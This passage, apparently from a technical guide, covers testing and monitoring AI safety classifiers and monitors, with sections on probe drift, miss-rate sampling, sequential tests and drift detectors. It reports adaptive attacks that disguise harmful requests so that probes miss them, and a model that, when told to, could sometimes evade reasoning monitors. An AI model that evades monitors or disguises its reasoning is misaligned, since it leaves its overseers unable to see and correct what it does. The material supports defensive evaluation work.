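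The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second layer made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Another version outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade can hide the effects of a change. If a new kind of prompt lowers the probe's scores from the middle band to below the lower threshold, attacks that the language model might have caught never reach it. If harmless prompts rise into the middle band, accuracy may hold steady while compute use multiplies. A regression test should therefore record, separately for harmful and harmless items, the share that reaches the language model.

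The cascade didn't solve the problem of adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests, and used an automated check to confirm that the replies were still harmful. Flash missed 21% of the disguised requests. The selected probe missed 42% of them, but only 2.4% of existing jailbreaks. Another probe missed only 4% of the disguised requests, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A team that tests a change only with old jailbreaks could therefore greatly overestimate how well its safeguard works.

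### A new version of the guarded model

A new model version may alter the activations that a probe reads. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, then froze the classifier and added random noise to the embeddings. At a noise level of 0.02, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is equivalent to random guessing.

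The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. This type of classifier assigns high confidence to any item far from its decision boundary. Noise can move an item far onto the wrong side of that boundary, which produces a wrong answer with high confidence. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily miss the collapse.

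It is doubtful that a real update would do this much damage. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as equivalent to turning each embedding by about 1°, but their formula implies a far larger change. It adds a separate random number, typically about 0.02 in size, to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding. Together these have a length of about:

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The embedding has a length of 1. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it, so adding the noise turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°.

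The noise also differs for every comment, which destroys information. A real update applies the same altered model to every text, so the embeddings of similar texts tend to shift in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding one fixed set of numbers to all embeddings, and reported an AUC close to 0.5 at the highest level. This result is hard to explain, because a fixed shift changes all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should barely affect their ranking.

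They also report that toxic comments were harder to separate in a model trained to follow instructions than in a base model without that training. But the instruction-trained model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so the difference may be due to size instead of training. They acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates, and list the size of real changes as an open question.

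Tests on real models show less degradation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on another. Each successor was derived from the base model its probe was trained on, so the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

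Fine-tuning can do more harm. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that frozen probes deteriorated after fine-tuning, but retraining them on the new activations restored most of their lost performance. The information was still in the model but in a somewhat different place. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most damage to probes that detect private information, whereas fine-tuning for safety left a probe for refusals fairly stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes also deteriorated after the researchers fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused no comparable drop.

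The miss rate can change even when the AUC doesn't, because the old threshold may no longer suit the new scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about this problem. Suppose harmless items score 0 on average and harmful items score 5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 2.8%. If an update lowers every score by 1, the AUC stays the same, but the miss rate rises to 18%. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores both error rates. A team should therefore use harmless traffic from the new model to reset the threshold before deciding whether the probe needs retraining.

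### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They depend on the model to write down what it is doing, so a new version of the model can weaken them even if the monitors and their settings stay the same.

OpenAI reported such a change when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. The company found no evidence that Astra hid secret messages in ordinary text.

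Most of this evidence comes from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a fall in flags can mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitor detects less of its misbehaviour. To tell these apart, a team needs cases where it already knows the model misbehaved.

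OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning. A regression test can measure the two sources separately by giving the monitor only the reasoning, then only the actions, then both. If the miss rate rises only when the monitor relies on reasoning, the team knows it needs to monitor actions more closely.

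### New kinds of text

Developers often train classifiers on text written by people, then use them on text written by machines. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, studied this with a classifier for self-harm content, which they trained on Reddit posts from a forum about suicide and a forum for teenagers.

On held-out posts, the classifier missed 4.0% of self-harm content and had a false positive rate of 1.8%. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the same posts, the miss rate rose to 30.2%, while the false positive rate barely changed. An automated measure of similarity suggested that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but one of the published examples lost several sentences, including the writer's statement that they felt alone. Some of the extra misses may therefore have come from lost content.

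On 20,000 items from internal chatbot logs, the classifier missed 64.0% of the self-harm content. The published percentages imply that it caught 32 of 89 harmful items. Its accuracy was higher than on the Reddit posts (99.4% against 97.2%) because nearly all the items were harmless and it passed most of those.

The logs differed from the training data in topic and format as well as authorship. The paraphrases changed mainly the wording, so they better isolate the effect of machine-written text. A team that expects several changes at once can test each one separately before testing them together.

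Zhang and Ren improved the classifier by adding a third category to its training data, made up of harmless log items that it had wrongly flagged. The new version missed 6 of the 89 harmful items and raised 18 false alarms instead of 74. The added examples came from the same source as the test items, so the improvement might be smaller on another company's traffic.

Launching a service in another language can also reduce how much a safeguard catches. When Leong asked the language model GPT-4o mini to rate the danger of 49 harmful prompts, it caught 41 in English but only 31 in Spanish. Translating existing test items is an easy first check, although translations may lack the slang and indirect phrasing that native speakers use.

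### Settings and software

A small configuration change can disable a monitor that is still as capable as before. The output limit on a reasoning model usually covers its hidden reasoning as well as its answer, so if the reasoning uses up the limit, the reply is empty. In Leong's tests, the monitors that failed all 100 attempts with a 16-token limit returned 99 or 100 valid scores with a 500-token limit, and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

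Leong measured how the failure depends on the limit, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

P(valid score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *T*₅₀)))

Here *T* is the limit in tokens, *T*₅₀ is the limit at which half the items receive a valid score, and *k* determines how steeply the curve rises. The harmful prompts ended with extra text from an automatic attack program.

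| | Simple harmless prompts | Harmful prompts with attack text |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₅₀ | 46 tokens | 117 tokens |
| *k* | 0.173 | 0.047 |
| Limit for 90% valid scores | 59 tokens | 164 tokens |
| Valid scores at 60 tokens, from the curve | 92% | 6% |

If a team tested the monitor with a 60-token limit on simple harmless prompts, it would conclude that the monitor nearly always works. But if the team's software treated an empty reply as "safe", about 94% of the attacks would pass without a score. The attack prompts were longer than the harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor needed more tokens for them because they were attacks or because they were longer. The exact numbers apply only to o3 at a low reasoning setting, with Leong's instructions.

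The opposite default causes false alarms. Leong's own software treated an empty reply as the highest danger score, and 12 of 31 models at first seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. When Leong retested nine of the 12 with a higher limit, they scored the harmless prompts 0. The software also misread two replies and recorded scores of 5 and 1,945 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure. The software could then retry with a higher limit or send the item to another check, and count how often this happens. To test this, a team can feed the software empty, garbled and out-of-range replies and see what it does with each.

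### A regression checklist

The pass marks below are suggestions for an operator who has already set an error ceiling and a maximum false positive rate. Both limits apply in every row.

| Change | Test | Additional pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs | Put known harmful items at the start, middle and end of harmless documents, up to the new maximum length | Both limits met at every length and position |
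| Longer conversations | Use conversations that escalate gradually, and harmless ones on the same topics | Both limits met for conversations alone |
| Longer agent tasks | Replay past incidents several times each | Monitor stops every severe action that recurs |
| New or fine-tuned guarded model | Run the same items through both versions, then reset the threshold on harmless traffic | No significant rise in misses by McNemar's test |
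| New model with written reasoning | Use known misbehaviour, and show the monitor reasoning, actions and both | Error ceiling met with the information available in service |
| New text source or language | Label a sample from the new source, and paraphrase or translate old items | Both limits met for each source and language |
| New token limit, monitor model or software | Run ordinary prompts and attacks, then feed in invalid replies | At least 99% valid scores for each group, and no invalid reply counted as safe |
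| New probe, threshold or cascade | Repeat all the tests above that apply, with fresh attacks | No significant rise in misses for any kind of attack |
| New policy | Relabel the test items under the new rules | Both limits met with the new labels |

A team needs enough attempts to test the 99% mark. If the true rate of valid scores were 99%, a team would see no failures in 300 attempts about 5% of the time. A run of 300 without failures is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is above 99%, but 20 attempts are too few to show this.

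Some changes happen without notice, especially when a monitor relies on another company's model. Leong cautions that the results may not be reproducible after a provider changes its model. An operator can catch such changes by running a small, fixed set of harmful and harmless items through the monitor every day. If the scores change abruptly or valid replies stop arriving, the operator can run the full set of tests that day instead of waiting for the next scheduled release.

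## Estimating the current miss rate from labelled samples

Regression tests measure how a component handles items the team has already collected. To estimate the miss rate on this month's traffic, someone has to label a sample of that traffic, and nearly all of it is harmless.

The examples in this section use a hypothetical service that receives 12 million requests a month, of which 1,200 (one in 10,000) are harmful. The classifier catches 1,140 of these and misses 60, so its miss rate is 5%. It also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 12,000. The team can see how many requests the classifier blocked and passed, but not how many in each group were harmful.

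The number of harmful requests caught is easy to estimate. About 9% of blocked requests are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 87 harmful ones, enough to estimate the total caught to within about 20%. The 60 misses are much harder to count because they are among nearly 12 million passed requests.

### Why a uniform audit fails

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 requests chosen at random from all traffic. On average, they would find one harmful request and 0.05 misses, so about 95% of such audits would find no misses.

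An audit that finds no missed harm is weak evidence that the classifier works. If missed harm makes up a share *p* of traffic, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the team samples 10,000 requests and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that missed harm is below 0.03% of traffic. But that limit is 3,600 requests a month, three times the number of harmful requests the service receives. Even if the classifier caught nothing, an audit of this size would find no misses 37% of the time.

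Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the number of labels grows as the harmful class becomes rarer. For a miss rate *m*, a harmful share ε and a desired standard error *w*, a uniform sample needs about:

*n* ≈ *m*(1 − *m*) / (*w*² × ε)

The team would need 4.75 million labels to estimate the 5% miss rate with a standard error of one percentage point, because only the harmful items among them help estimate it. It would need at most 2,500 labels to estimate the classifier's overall accuracy with the same standard error, since every label counts towards that estimate.

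### Sampling by score

Many misses score just below the threshold, so reviewers will find more of them if they concentrate on the passed items with the highest scores. To get an unbiased estimate from such a lopsided sample, the team takes these steps:

1. Give each passed item *i* a known probability πᵢ of selection, higher for higher scores.
2. Select items at random with these probabilities and label them.
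3. Count each harmful item in the sample as 1/πᵢ items, and add up the results to estimate the number of misses, *M*.
4. Divide *M* by the sum of *M* and the number of harmful items caught.

An item with a 20% chance of selection counts as five. Each missed item enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then counts as 1/πᵢ, so on average it contributes exactly one to the total. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If the software selects each item independently, its variance is:

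Var(*M*) = Σ (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, summed over all missed items

A missed item that had a tiny chance of selection adds a large amount to this sum if it is sampled. Suppose the team labels 20% of the 100,000 highest-scoring passed requests and 0.1% of the rest, about 31,900 in total. If all 60 misses are in the high-scoring group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 15. A uniform sample with the same number of labels would have a standard error of 150. But if 10 of the 60 have low scores, the standard error of the score-weighted estimate rises to about 100. In 99% of months the sample would contain none of those 10, and the estimate would average 50. In the other 1%, the sample would include a low-scoring miss, which would add 1,000 to the estimate.

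Attackers look for prompts that score low, so a safeguard is especially likely to have this problem. One remedy is to mix in some uniform sampling, as *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) does for records in a database. With *N* items and scores *s*, each draw picks item *i* with probability:

*q*ᵢ = η × √*s*ᵢ / Σ√*s* + (1 − η)/*N*

The square root gives an item with a score of 0.64 eight times the sampling weight of an item with a score of 0.01, instead of 64 times. This minimises the variance of the estimate if the score equals the true probability of harm. The second term limits the damage from scores that are badly wrong. With η = 0.9, every item is at least a tenth as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample, so no item can count for more than ten times what it would count for in that sample.

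Another remedy is to divide the traffic into groups, such as languages or model versions, and sample by score within each group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares this combination with simpler designs. The figures below are relative efficiencies, or roughly how many times as many labels a uniform sample would need for an equally accurate estimate.

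| Data and number of labels | Model's error rate | Groups only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 100 | 1.0% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnoses, 50 | 2.5% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Proprietary data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data, 2,500 | 0.44% | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

On the cancer data, where the scores predicted the model's errors poorly, sampling by score did slightly worse than uniform sampling. None of these models was a safeguard, and even an error rate of 0.44% is nearly 900 times the share of missed harm in the hypothetical service.

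The team can also improve the selection probabilities as it learns where the misses are. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates them after each batch of labels and records the probability it used to select each item, so the weights remain correct. The method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests.

### Random forwarding

The team can avoid relying on scores by sending a random 5% of passed requests to a stronger reviewer, such as a larger model with more time to reason. Each harmful request the reviewer finds then counts as 20 misses in the estimate.

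Suppose the reviewer finds three misses in a month. Dividing by the 5% sampling rate gives an estimate of 3/0.05 = 60 misses in total. The 95% confidence interval for the expected count in the sample runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so the true total could be anywhere from about 12 to 175. With 1,140 harmful requests caught, the miss rate would be between 1% and 13%. If the error ceiling were 10%, the team couldn't tell whether the classifier was still fit for service.

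Pooling four months of samples, which together contain 12 misses, narrows the range to 31–105 misses a month, or a miss rate of 2.6% to 8.4%. That is below the ceiling, but pooling can obscure a failure in the last month.

The intervals also assume that finds are independent, but one attacker who sends 100 variants of a prompt will probably account for about five finds. Counting accounts or techniques as well as requests would show when finds are related in this way.

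Forwarding 5% means 600,000 reviews a month, far too many for people to do. The standard error is about 34. That is higher than for score-weighted sampling when all the misses score high, but much lower than for score-weighted sampling when some of them don't. An attack that the classifier scores at zero is as likely to reach the reviewer as any other attack.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the team sends its own set of known harmful requests through the live system and records which ones the component lets through. If the component misses none of 300, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. One miss would raise this bound to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

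When a labelled sample is small, one item can decide whether a classifier passes. Sandoval and Topcu used 300 labelled items to test whether a repaired classifier met their standard. It passed in four of five training runs and fell short by one unsafe item in the fifth.

Seeded tests, like the daily check for unannounced changes, can expose sudden faults quickly. If a faulty update made the component miss half of all harmful requests, ten seeds a day would have a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault on the first day. The team has to tag the seeds so it can discard any harmful replies to them and exclude them from its abuse statistics.

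The 1% bound applies only to attacks like the seeds. Suppose the seeds cover techniques that make up 80% of harmful traffic, and the component misses 1% of that traffic. If it misses everything in the other 20%, its real miss rate is 20.8%, while the seeded tests still show a 1% miss rate. Random forwarding can find techniques the seeds don't cover, and the team can then add them to the seeds.

Seeds for agent monitors are harder to make, because the agent itself has to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. OpenAI can then also check whether its safeguards would detect the misbehaviour. It warns that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool responses. An agent that suspects a test may act differently, in which case the monitor is tested on behaviour unlike what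 it sees in real use.

### Searching for rare failures

Recent research aims to find rare failures with fewer labels or trials. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers, which are simple and need little compute, with reasoning models to identify the data most worth evaluating. Judging by its name, LASER seems to work in a loop. A reasoning model labels some conversations, a logistic classifier learns what the failures have in common, and the reasoning model then labels the conversations the classifier ranks highest. A loop like this would find variants of known failures more easily than new kinds of failure.

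*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown misbehaviour by studying how users respond to the guarded model. User reactions are less useful for finding harmful requests that a safeguard missed, because users who get the harmful help they asked for seldom complain.

A search that finds many failures doesn't show how common they are unless the team knows each item's chance of selection. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares two ways of predicting how often a new model will misbehave after release, using four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Predictions based on each new model's responses in realistic deployment conditions were better than those based on production data that the researchers had selected adversarially. A team can therefore search wherever it likes for new kinds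 of attack, but it should estimate the miss rate from a random sample.

Other methods estimate a tiny probability without waiting for the event itself. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly ten million random samples, according to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method instead works in steps. It keeps the tenth of the samples closest to failure, generates more like them, and again keeps the closest tenth. Five steps of 20,000 samples each, 100,000 in total, reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

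Wang and colleagues measured closeness to a jailbreak using the activations of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. When at least 1 in 1,000 simulated users was an attacker, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method also needs labelled data to work out what proportion of the samples near failure are real jailbreaks. Drift would change that proportion, so an operator would need to label samples of current traffic to keep the estimate accurate.

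*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates rare failure rates by blending a language model with a version that no longer refuses requests. As the blend approached the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line. If the model complied 10% of the time when the blend was 60% original and 1% when it was 80% original, the line would predict 0.1% for the original model. This method estimates the failure rate of the guarded model, not of its safeguards, and it assumes the line stays straight where failures are too rare to check.

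### When the reviewer makes mistakes

All the estimates so far assume that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, and that a share *p* of the sample is harmful. The share that the reviewer reports as harmful is:

*q* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

For example, suppose a reviewer with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate reports 68 of 1,000 items as harmful. The corrected share of harmful items is (0.068 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.055, or about 55 items. The reviewer found 49 of them and wrongly reported 19 harmless ones.

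The correction fails when harm is very rare. If 600,000 forwarded requests include three real misses, a reviewer with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would wrongly report about 600 requests. Subtracting 600 doesn't remove the error, because the number of false reports varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 24. After correction and multiplication by 20, the estimate has a standard error of more than 500 misses, while the true value is 60. Having a person check the 600 or so reported requests works better because it removes most of the false reports. The team then only has to divide the remaining count by the reviewer's recall.

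A reviewer can drift too. If the reviewer's recall in the example fell from 90% to 60% and the team kept using the old figure, its estimate would fall from 55 harmful items to 36, and about a third of the harm would seem to have disappeared. The team can catch this by regularly adding items with known labels to the reviewer's queue and measuring both error rates again.

Blind spots that the reviewer shares with the component are harder to detect. The correction needs the reviewer's recall on the items that the component missed, which may be much lower than its recall on harmful items in general. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of all harmful requests but only 40% of those that get past the classifier. If it found 24 misses, a team using the 90% figure would estimate 27 in total instead of 60. Leong found some overlap even between different classifiers. Of 49 attacks that targeted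 only a classifier called DeBERTa and fooled it, 12 also got past Llama Guard. Human specialists who can see an account's history may catch some attacks that two similar models would both miss.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) corrects for errors in a model's labels without assuming anything about its error rates. The model labels a large sample, and both people and the model label a small one. Suppose the component's error rate, based on the model's labels, is 4.0% on the large sample and 3.8% on the small one. If people's labels put the rate on the small sample at 5.0%, the correction is the difference between 5.0% and 3.8%, or 1.2 points, and the estimate is 5.2%. Because people label new items in every round, the correction keeps up as the model drifts. But the method treats people's labels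 as true, and the small sample still has to contain enough harmful items.

### Tracking the miss rate as labels arrive

A team that receives new labels every week will want to check each time whether the component has exceeded its ceiling. An ordinary statistical test allows for only one check, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the team runs a separate test on each week's data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%.

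Adding each week's data to one growing sample doesn't solve this, since every check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. An ordinary bound designed for a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded it when they checked repeatedly as data arrived.

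The team could divide the 5% among the checks, giving later ones less. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the tenth check would get only 0.03%, so only very strong evidence would raise an alarm at that point. They recommend a time-uniform confidence bound instead. A 95% time-uniform lower bound has at most a 5% chance of ever rising above the true value, even if the team checks after every label and stops whenever it likes.

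One way to construct such a bound is to imagine a gambler betting that the miss rate is above the ceiling. Say the ceiling is 10% and the gambler starts with $1. Each time a labelled harmful item arrives, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2.8 if the component missed it and by 0.8 if the component caught it. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is:

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

The gambler therefore can't expect to make a profit unless the miss rate is above 10%. If the rate is 10% or lower, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to 1 in 20. The team can therefore raise an alarm when the gambler reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Repeating the game for other possible miss rates gives the lower bound, which is the lowest rate the gambler has not yet ruled out.

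If the miss rate were 30%, the gambler would typically reach $20 after about 20 harmful items. If it were 15%, the same bets would lose money in the long run, and smaller bets would take about 250 items to reach $20. Practical methods therefore adjust the bets as results come in. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general pattern, in which the expected delay is shorter for more severe shifts.

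The hypothetical service could supply these items by forwarding 5% of all its traffic, both blocked and passed. This would yield about 60 harmful items a month, each as likely to be a miss as any other harmful request. The team could then detect a miss rate of 30% in about ten days and a rate of 15% in about four months.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use time-uniform bounds to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They compute an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment and add a tolerance, such as five percentage points. They raise an alarm only when the lower bound on the error rate after deployment exceeds this total. A fixed error ceiling can be used in place of the total. If new users write in an unfamiliar style but the component catches their harmful requests as often as before, the shift is harmless and the test has only a small chance of raising an alarm.

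The visible difference between new and old data is a poor guide to how harmful the shift is. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tested for a ten-point rise in a classifier's error rate. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently did harm, although it was arguably the mildest to a person.

The method tracks the average error rate since the test began, which can delay an alarm by months when the rate changes partway through. If a component's miss rate jumps from 5% to 25% after ten months, the average takes more than three months to reach 10%. To shorten this delay, the team can start a new test every day and respond to whichever raises an alarm first. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average time from deployment to the first false alarm, instead of a limit on the chance of ever having one. If each test has a false alarm rate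 of 0.1%, that minimum is 1,000 days.

Adding model-made labels to true labels speeds up detection slightly. Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered test questions, with one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. They began adding harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The test using both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the test using only true labels. The quality of the labelling model made more difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, which was 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

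## Raising a drift alarm without labels

Labelled samples may take months to reveal a rise in the miss rate. A drift detector can react within minutes because it doesn't need labels. It compares a component's recent scores or inputs with a saved reference sample and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The alarm doesn't show whether the component is making more mistakes, so the team still has to investigate.

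### Comparing scores

A common detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Leong's version compares a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample of scores from normal traffic. For every possible score *x*, it finds the share of scores at or below *x* in each set. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_window(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|

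Here is a hypothetical window of 100 scores, compared at four points:

| Score *x* | Reference scores at or below *x* | Window scores at or below *x* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 62% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 69% | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% | 0.11 |

If no other point has a larger gap, *D* is 0.21. Standard statistical tables can't show whether that is unusual, because the detector checks again after every request and each window overlaps the last. Leong instead ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless requests, recorded the highest *D* in each stream, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. In one test the threshold was 0.187, so the window in the table would raise an alarm.

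A larger reference sample makes the detector more sensitive. That test used 500 reference scores, and when a new kind of request made up 30% of traffic, the detector detected the change in all 10 streams. With only 100 reference scores, the threshold had to be 0.292, and the change was detected in 4 of the 10 streams.

If a new kind of request makes up a share ε of traffic, it can change the KS statistic *D* by at most ε, apart from random variation. For example, a request type that makes up 5% of traffic can't change *D* by more than about 0.05, however unusual its scores are.

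### Comparing embeddings

New requests can differ from old ones in content but receive similar scores. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares embeddings. It measures the similarity of two embeddings with a kernel, such as:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The detector then calculates:

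MMD² = (average *k* within the window) + (average *k* within the reference) − 2 × (average *k* between window and reference)

If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set but 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the two sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to 0.

MMD detected the change in all 120 streams Leong tested it on. Its false alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier, but each rate comes from only 30 harmless windows. MMD also had an easier task than the KS test did in Leong's experiments, because every window MMD checked after the change contained only new requests.

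### Betting that traffic hasn't changed

The gambler who bet on labelled items can also bet on unlabelled scores. The bets concern how each new score ranks among the reference scores. With *n* reference scores and no ties, the rank gives a conformal *p*-value:

*p* = (number of reference scores above the new one + *u*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. If 4 of 99 reference scores are higher than the new score, *p* is between 0.04 and 0.05. As long as traffic stays the same, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

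*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple bet on high scores. For each *p*-value *p*, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − *p*, which averages 1 when traffic hasn't changed. A *p*-value of 0.045 multiplies the money by 1.455, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Eight *p*-values of 0.045 in a row turn $1 into just over $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5% if traffic stays the same. Statisticians call the gambler's running total a conformal test martingale. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces the method to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003.

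The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Real traffic often breaks this condition. One user may send 30 similar requests in a row, and the mix of users may change between morning and night. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people's interactions with a language model depend on one another and adapt over time.

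In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran a martingale detector on forecasting models' errors for five real data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. With a 5% limit on false alarms, about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of these alarms could reflect real changes in the data, but the detector also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. On exchangeable scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

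In Han and Qu's system, each alarm also triggered an automatic adjustment to the forecasts. On the weather data, repeated adjustments made one large error about 12 times worse. The system they monitored kept updating itself, unlike a frozen safety classifier, but the result is still a good reason for alarms to trigger an investigation instead of an automatic repair.

Leong applied a martingale detector to safety classifiers. The detector had a false alarm rate of 0% to 1%, although the harmless test scores came from the same 500 scores as the reference. For some classifiers, it was much less sensitive than the KS detector. When new requests made up 20% of traffic to Llama Guard 3, it raised an alarm in 13% of streams, and the KS detector did so in 97%.

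### Choosing an alarm threshold

A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases the detection delay, the number of requests between the change and the alarm. The right balance depends on how much traffic the detector checks. In Leong's main experiment, 5.6% of the harmless streams of 500 requests raised a false alarm. The hypothetical service with 12 million requests a month receives 400,000 a day, or 800 such streams. A detector with the same false alarm rate would raise about 45 false alarms a day there.

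If the detector checked a random 1% of requests, the team would get roughly one false alarm every two days. A delay of 40 checked requests would then span 4,000 requests, which arrive in about 15 minutes. For a large service, sampling therefore delays detection only slightly when a change is big.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure lets a team set a minimum for the average time between false alarms. A new gambler starts with $1 at every request, and the detector raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches *c* dollars. If traffic stays exchangeable, the average time to a false alarm is at least *c* requests. At 4,000 checked requests a day, a threshold of 20,000 gives an average of at least five days, and a threshold of 120,000 gives at least a month.

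After a real change, the gamblers' money grows exponentially, so the delay depends on the logarithm of *c*:

delay ≈ ln(*c*) / (average growth in log money per request)

Raising the threshold from 20,000 to 120,000 makes false alarms six times rarer. If the money typically grows by 10% per request, it also lengthens the delay by 18%, from about 104 requests to 123. If the change is subtler and the money grows by only 0.1% per request, the delay rises from about 2.5 days to 2.9.

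Detectors with a longer memory can find smaller changes. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their normal level:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is the new score in standard deviations above the normal mean, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. In Leong's simulation, a KS detector with a window of 100 detected new requests in at least 80% of streams only once they made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM reached that rate when they made up 4%, the smallest share tested, but took about 930 requests to detect them.

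### Four classifiers and five kinds of change

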